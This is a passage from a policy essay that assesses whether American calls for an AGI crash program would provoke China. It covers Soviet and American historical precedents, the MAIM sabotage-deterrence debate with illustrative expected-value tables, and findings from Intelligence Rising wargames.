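| A-135, missile defense for Moscow | Approved 1978 | Entered experimental service in 1989 |
| IS-MU, a ground-launched antisatellite weapon | 1984 or earlier | In service 1991–1993 |
| Kontakt, an air-launched antisatellite weapon | 1984 | Its interceptor never flew |
| Naryad-V, a ground-launched antisatellite weapon | 1985 | One known antisatellite flight test, in 1990 |
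| Kamin, space mines | 1985 | Probably ended after the Soviet breakup |
| Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead | 1987 | Missile canceled in 1989, warhead tested in 1990 and 2004 |

Priorities for Skif changed quickly. In 1985 the leadership wanted a spacecraft in orbit by the next year, even if it was mostly a mockup. After Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, argued over tests in space at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, officials removed every experiment that might look like a weapons test. The Politburo approved the launch in May 1987 only at the last moment, and a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit.

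By then Moscow had found a cheaper answer. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American defense rather than copy it. The plans approved in 1987 included faster-burning rockets, decoys and weapons against American satellites. Most of this required only proven technology, and officials kept the missile measures as contingency plans and never carried them out. Knowing that they could defeat SDI, Soviet leaders stopped insisting on limits to it, and later that year the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* likewise reports that scholars who searched the archives found no panicky response.

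Even so, Podvig concludes that SDI complicated arms control and strengthened the people in Moscow who benefited from confrontation. Political leaders who doubted the industry's plans in 1985 had no alternative to offer until talks with the Americans made progress. Chinese chip makers or military laboratories could similarly use an American call for an AGI Manhattan Project to get money for projects they have long wanted.

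Podvig relies heavily on one official's papers, so he may have missed decisions made elsewhere. But the papers come from the part of the party that supervised the defense industry, where a crash response should have been hard to overlook.

### The American reaction to China's 2017 plan

The fourth case reverses the roles, with Americans interpreting China's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Within days, Axios published *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). The article traced the plan to Chinese alarm at AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best player of the board game Go, and called that defeat China's Sputnik moment. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* adds that Chinese planners seem to have used American AI strategy as a reference point.

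This looks like the spiral that critics of race talk describe. An American company achieved something impressive, China answered with a national plan, and Americans took the plan as a challenge. That December the think tank CNAS published *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017), and the rest of the title said the United States had to match it. Another article posted by CNAS (2017) that week put China's deadline for leading the world at 2025, earlier than the plan did, and reported that Eric Schmidt found China's ambitions completely believable.

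Two years later, Scola and Savage were still citing the goal in *We are being outspent. We are being outpaced*, where they asked whether another Sputnik moment was coming. On 14 January 2025, in *China's AI Surge*, Manning (2025) announced "the new Sputnik moment" and a technological arms race. Six days later, DeepSeek released the model that prompted Schumer to use the phrase, so Americans were already making the comparison before the release.

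Unlike the missile analysts, these writers could not blame a lack of information, because the plan was public and soon translated into English. One of its concrete targets was a core AI industry with an output of 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) by 2020. A phrase about leading the world was easier to remember than such targets and more useful in an argument for American spending.

The practical American response was slower and harder to attribute to China's plan. Congress created a national security commission on AI in 2018, with Schmidt as its chair, and in February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. The United States would probably have taken similar steps without the plan, given the progress of AI and the growing trade conflict with China. No American administration responded to the plan with a crash program, and an official commission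 did not call for one until seven years later.

The plan was also a stronger signal than the commission's recommendation, because it came from China's cabinet, which can direct ministries and provinces. If seven years of American alarm about a cabinet's plan led to only this much, an advisory body's recommendation should have less effect. But the case also shows that a single quotable goal can become standard evidence of hostile intent. Chinese writers could quote "racing to and acquiring" AGI for just as long, whether or not the recommendation is adopted.

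### What the cases have in common

The governments in these cases reacted most strongly after seeing a rival's technology work. Stalin acted after Hiroshima, the missile scare followed Sputnik, and Moscow approved Kontakt after an American test. Statements without a demonstration mostly helped people who already wanted a bigger program, such as the Soviet space ministries. By this standard, a powerful new American model should worry Beijing more than a recommendation to build one. Until it produced results, a funded crash program would worry Beijing more than the recommendation but less than the model.

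In all four cases, the rivalry existed before the announcement. The announcement changed only how fast the rivalry moved or how easily each side could consider stopping.

Four cases chosen because they are famous cannot show how often a call or a crash program provokes a response, since histories rarely record announcements that rivals ignored. Including other cases would also change the balance of evidence. *Are you really in a race?* mentions the Soviet biological weapons program of the 1970s, the largest in history. President Nixon had publicly given up American biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviets assumed that the Americans would cheat, which was part of their reason for cheating themselves. A government that distrusts its rival may believe its threats but dismiss its promises of restraint, so ending the calls for an AGI project would not necessarily reassure Beijing.

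### Where AI differs

Governments paid for the bomb, the missiles and SDI, but companies are paying for most American AI. Chan says four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is about 2% of US GDP, roughly five times the share spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year. A state program would have to be very large to make much difference through money alone.

AI also has civilian customers. CNAS (2021) compared it to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. Skif, by contrast, had no use except as a weapon, so it stopped when Soviet leaders lost interest. A data center that China built out of fear of an American project could keep earning money after the fear had passed, which would make the response harder to reverse.

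There is also no obvious equivalent of the cheap countermeasures that reassured Moscow in 1987. Decoys can defeat a missile defense, but they can't make up for a rival's better scientists, hackers and weapons designers. But catching up may be easier. A Lawfare article argues that knowledge about AI leaks so readily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too.

The size of data centers should make a repeat of the missile gap less likely. American analysts in 1960 could not find most Soviet launch sites, whereas a data center that draws a gigawatt of power is hard to hide from a satellite. But a satellite can't show what the chips are doing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so drive others into expensive attempts to match it.

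*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) therefore recommends that any American project spend heavily on finding out how far China has progressed. It notes that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress, and that an analyst could have predicted how well DeepSeek's model would perform by extending existing trends. China would need equally good information about the United States, but a secret government program would cut off some of it. Flerov's experience suggests that Chinese scientists would notice when American researchers stopped publishing.

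## Whether a rival would carry out sabotage

When Flerov guessed that other countries were secretly working on a bomb, he urged Stalin to build one too. The theory of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) predicts that a government in that position today would try to stop its rival instead. Chinese leaders would sabotage an American project only if they detected it in time, thought its success would threaten their survival, could disable it for long enough to matter, and expected a response they could bear.

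Let p be the probability, as Beijing sees it, that an American project will soon succeed, L the harm to China if it does, e the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C the harm China expects from the American response. Sabotage is worthwhile for China when p × e × L is greater than C, so a strong case on one factor can make up for a weak case on another. A government that feared subjugation might therefore attack on thin evidence that the project would soon succeed, but only if the attack was likely to work or the response was likely to be mild.

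Delaney, who reviewed the debate over MAIM in December 2025, roughly estimates the odds of a similar chain of events. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. His estimates also imply a 42% chance of a damaging Chinese attack and about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which is probably the most likely route to a major war. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can doubt MAIM would keep the peace and still think an attack fairly likely.

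### A threat to survival

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that American AI could threaten China's survival. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI will not free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To disarm China, the United States would have to destroy nearly all of China's nuclear weapons at once, using a system it could never test in realistic conditions. China could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements and ways of delivering a bomb without missiles. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the American population, yet the United States still can't safely invade it.

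If Chinese leaders agree with Fearon, L is much smaller than MAIM assumes. But his argument covers only the deliberate use of AI against China, and he says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own. Nuclear weapons would be little help against a superintelligence outside human control, which Delaney points out could disempower both countries.

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, Chinese leaders may not believe him. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect of AI than on what it can do. Hendrycks and Khoja think that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether and that no government can base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about self-improving AI. They expect Chinese analysts to understand this as well as American ones do.

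Some evidence suggests that Chinese analysts didn't see it this way in September 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by Mazarr, reports that most accounts of official thinking in China describe a gradual competition, in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model, rather than a fear of sudden defeat. Delaney adds that more of the influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that these views may be changing, though it did not warn of China losing a race.

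### Seeing it in time

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither government can watch the other well enough for MAIM to work. He accepts that spies can track chips and data centers, but says these are poor indicators of progress that comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior American officials for this reason. At least a dozen American labs are working on advanced models, often at several sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than a foreign intelligence service can confirm it.

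A government with poor intelligence on a rival's AI projects can miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The Chinese government has since explored creating such a service to make use of underused data centers.

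He thinks China may have the easier job for now, because security at American labs is poor. If the US government ran a secret program, Beijing might learn that it existed but not how far it had progressed, which could be the most dangerous combination.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, raises a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks had suggested that a rival should step in when thousands of AIs are doing AI research with no human help. Abecassis thinks this may be too late, since such research could produce a decisive weapon before anyone reacts. An earlier line is also hard to draw, because companies move toward automated research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A model trained to write software also gets better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. Even the developers often can't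 predict what a new model will be able to do, so a foreign spy has little chance of predicting it.

Abecassis also calls the argument circular. MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will lead rivals to accept inspections, but a government would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that warning. Limited sabotage early on could also show a rival where the limits are.

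The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if a national power grid went down, but even an AI project's own staff might disagree about when it had passed a given threshold. Early sabotage also serves as a warning only if the victim correctly guesses what it was meant to discourage.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is a fair defense of their policy, but it means a crash program would still face the danger. They accept that governments unable to see each other clearly might attack early or by mistake. If Chinese leaders believed that missing one real threat would end their independence, they could rationally accept acting on several false alarms to avoid missing it.

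### Whether a delay would be enough

Mazarr recalls an earlier RAND commentary in which he, Mueller and Iskander Rehman doubted that either country could carry out the attacks MAIM requires. They thought neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Covert sabotage would be easier, but Abecassis expects it to slow a project rather than end it. Developers who discover tampering can restore an earlier version of the model. He cites Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. It was among the most successful operations of its kind, but it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the AI tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

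If sabotage only causes delay, the threat of it may not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that continues and is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Mazarr adds that a country that finished its project before the attack could then prevent the attack, so the threat might even encourage it to hurry.

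Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection. If it kept fortifying its sites after repeated warnings, other governments would learn what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

The critics may be too quick to count sabotage as a failure if it only causes delay. Most estimates put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones, so a six-month delay, Delaney's threshold for successful sabotage, would let China catch up if its own work continued undisturbed. That work would probably be disrupted too, since the United States would have strong reason to retaliate with sabotage of its own. Delay is also less useful against the danger of losing control of AI, because it only postpones that danger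 unless the two governments use the time to reach an agreement.

### The American response

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation." They argue that rivals would disrupt a project because it threatened them, not to punish an earlier attack, and that the risk of anonymous sabotage can still discourage the builder.

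This is a good answer about what might deter Washington, but it leaves out what might deter Beijing. Before attacking, Chinese leaders would have to consider how the United States would respond. Delaney thinks fear of escalation is a strong reason for them to hold back, especially if Washington had publicly promised to retaliate. AI data centers also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might not see an attack as limited even if Beijing meant it to be. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense, but an American president whose data centers had just been hit is unlikely to accept this reasoning.

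A covert attack would do Beijing less harm than an open one. Mueller observes that governments find it hard to credibly threaten retaliation for attacks that the attacker can deny. The table uses invented figures to show how much this could matter. It assumes that subjugation would be a harm of 100, that covert sabotage has a 20% chance of preventing it and an expected harm to Beijing of 1, and that an open attack has a 50% chance and an expected harm of 40. Each percentage in the table is how sure Beijing would have to be that the project was about to succeed before that kind of attack made sense.

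| Assumptions | Covert sabotage | Open attack |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 80% |
| Success would do China half as much harm | 10% | Never |
| Sabotage is half as likely to work | 10% | Never |
| The American response is half as costly | 2.5% | 40% |

With these figures, an open attack makes sense only if Beijing is nearly sure of its intelligence and every other assumption holds. An open attack never makes sense if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect China, or if Abecassis is right that sabotage rarely works. Covert sabotage is worth trying on much weaker evidence, so the main danger may be a covert operation that goes further than its planners intended or that the Americans trace to China.

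Since Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, researchers at RAND have proposed alternatives to MAIM. Mazarr thinks MAIM has the lesson of the Cold War backward, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, while MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first. He wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to prepare their own societies to withstand harm from AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes resilience, in this case for the American AI industry, as a way to deter conflict without slowing the industry's progress.

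Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend understandings against fortifying AI sites, which conflicts with making AI projects harder to attack. Both positions have some merit. An AI industry that is already dispersed and well defended is a poor target, but a rival might strike while the defenses were still being built.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether a government might go to war to gain the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. In another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that preventive attack is more likely as a way to keep a monopoly on AGI than as a way to prevent one. A successful crash program could therefore make the United States the more likely attacker, and Chinese leaders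 who expected this would have another reason to fear the program.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

Governments have attacked other countries' nuclear programs several times, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's program as a parallel to MAIM. In most of these cases the target was much weaker than the attacker or already at war with it:

| Attacker and target | Position of the target | What happened |
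|---|---|---|
| Allies against Germany's heavy water supply in Norway, 1943–44 | At war with the attackers | Carried out |
| United States against China, 1963–64 | No nuclear weapons yet | Considered and rejected |
| Soviet Union against China, 1969 | Small nuclear arsenal | Threatened but not carried out |
| Israel against Iraq, 1981 | No nuclear weapons | Carried out |
| Israel against Syria, 2007 | No nuclear weapons | Carried out |
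| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025 | No nuclear weapons | Carried out |

The American decision in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear program is the most informative case for a rivalry between great powers. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev about acting against the program, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The following year, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the drawbacks and risks of an attack. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike that September, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States held back even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. China would have far more to fear today if it attacked American AI, because it would be attacking a nuclear-armed country.

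The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China. After the two countries fought on their border in 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Americans gave no encouragement. The strike never came, but the threat helped bring China into talks that autumn. This gives MAIM a little support, although the talks were about the border and China kept its nuclear weapons.

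The attacks on weaker states had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein then turned to a larger, better hidden effort to enrich uranium. Syria neither retaliated for the 2007 raid nor, as far as is known, rebuilt its reactor. Israel did not publicly admit to that raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria to do nothing. Iran responded to the June 2025 strikes by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

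The Allied attacks in Norway show how easily an attacker can overestimate a program. Commandos and bombers attacked a plant that supplied heavy water for German reactor research, and both attackers and Norwegian civilians were killed. Hitler had already decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied attacks on nuclear programs that governments considered or carried out between 1941 and 2000. They found that governments were more likely to consider or carry out an attack when they had already fought the other country, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had conflicting foreign policies. China fought the United States in Korea and disagrees with it on much of foreign policy, so two of these conditions hold with China as the potential attacker.

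A country with nuclear weapons can still be attacked on its own territory. Fearon mentions a 2025 operation in which Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields there. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain. But both attacks happened during wars, and neither is much evidence that China would start one. They are more relevant to what might happen if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Mueller and Delaney both think AI sites could be attacked in such a war, even if AI wasn't the cause of it.

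An AI program is also a more dispersed target than a nuclear reactor. Israel could set Iraq back by destroying one reactor, but American companies train and run their models at many sites and could shift some of the work after an attack.

### Simulated races

No country has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival that was close to superintelligence, so some researchers have asked people to act out the decision. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Sessions usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

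Each turn, a team could devise and take two policy actions and decide how to divide its AI research. It could keep either choice secret. All the teams committed to their choices before learning what the others had done, and a facilitator then worked out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. The game tracked each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. It ended around when someone developed "radically transformative AI", which is roughly equivalent to AGI.

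In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader. The typical attack was a Chinese cyber operation against an American company's project. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team moved against Taiwan mainly because of competition for computing power. No team ever chose to delay its final system over safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

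These results made Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They came to think an agreement protecting the independence of both countries' systems of government was critical to a good outcome, because without one the losing side would have reason to fear for its survival. Delaney doubts that any such promise could bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's late deal has the same weakness.

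The games are weak evidence about what real leaders would do. The players wouldn't suffer the consequences of a war. They also knew the game was nearly over, so they had little reason to protect relationships or wait for better intelligence. AI advanced faster in the games than their designers expected it to in reality, and transformative AI was the prize. In effect, the games assumed the first step of the sabotage argument, that success would be decisive, and tested only how players would respond.

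The people playing China's leaders were mostly Western. Of the 43 sessions, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China, and many players worked on AI risk or were training to. The facilitators designed the game, ruled on its outcomes and co-wrote the paper. They filled in the standard record for only 17 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

The games are more useful for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. They show that intelligent people who know about AI can persuade themselves to attack within a few hours. The same players stole AI secrets in nearly every game but attacked the AI leader in only some, a comparison that depends less on how often real leaders attack.

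### What a call alone would bring

A call for a crash program does not itself create a target for sabotage. When the commission published its recommendation, no such American program existed, so there was no site to damage or training run to disrupt. A Chinese official who took the recommendation seriously would first want spies to find out whether Congress was likely to fund the program, who would run it and what the companies were already doing.

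Hendrycks and Khoja note that it takes little to prompt intelligence agencies to spy on a rival's AI, or military cyber units to prepare attacks on its data centers. If so, both were probably happening before anyone proposed an AGI Manhattan Project. A call for one might still lead a rival to give AI higher priority, or to spy on the Energy Department and the Pentagon as well as the companies. Either effect would be real but hard to detect.

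Mueller thinks Beijing might not want to stop the American effort. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, take what it could through espionage, and rely on China's strength in putting technology to use. Sabotage would then harm China's own interests. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government crash program would remove that doubt, giving them one less reason to hold off.

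Chinese companies already learn much from American models, including by training their own on the outputs. Suppose losing this source of knowledge through covert sabotage would do China 5 units of harm on the scale used earlier, on top of the expected harm of 1 from the American response. Beijing would then have to be 30% sure, instead of 5%, that a project was about to succeed before covert sabotage made sense, and no recommendation from an advisory commission could make it that sure.

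Espionage is also dangerous. Arnold points out that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to build AGI first. Americans who found Chinese software in a laboratory's network might not know whether it was there to monitor the laboratory's work, copy it or destroy it. They could easily assume the worst, shut the intruders out and perhaps retaliate.

If a running program kept its best models to itself and shut out Chinese spies, the penalty of 5 for lost knowledge would disappear, and the certainty needed for covert sabotage to make sense would fall from 30% back to 5%.
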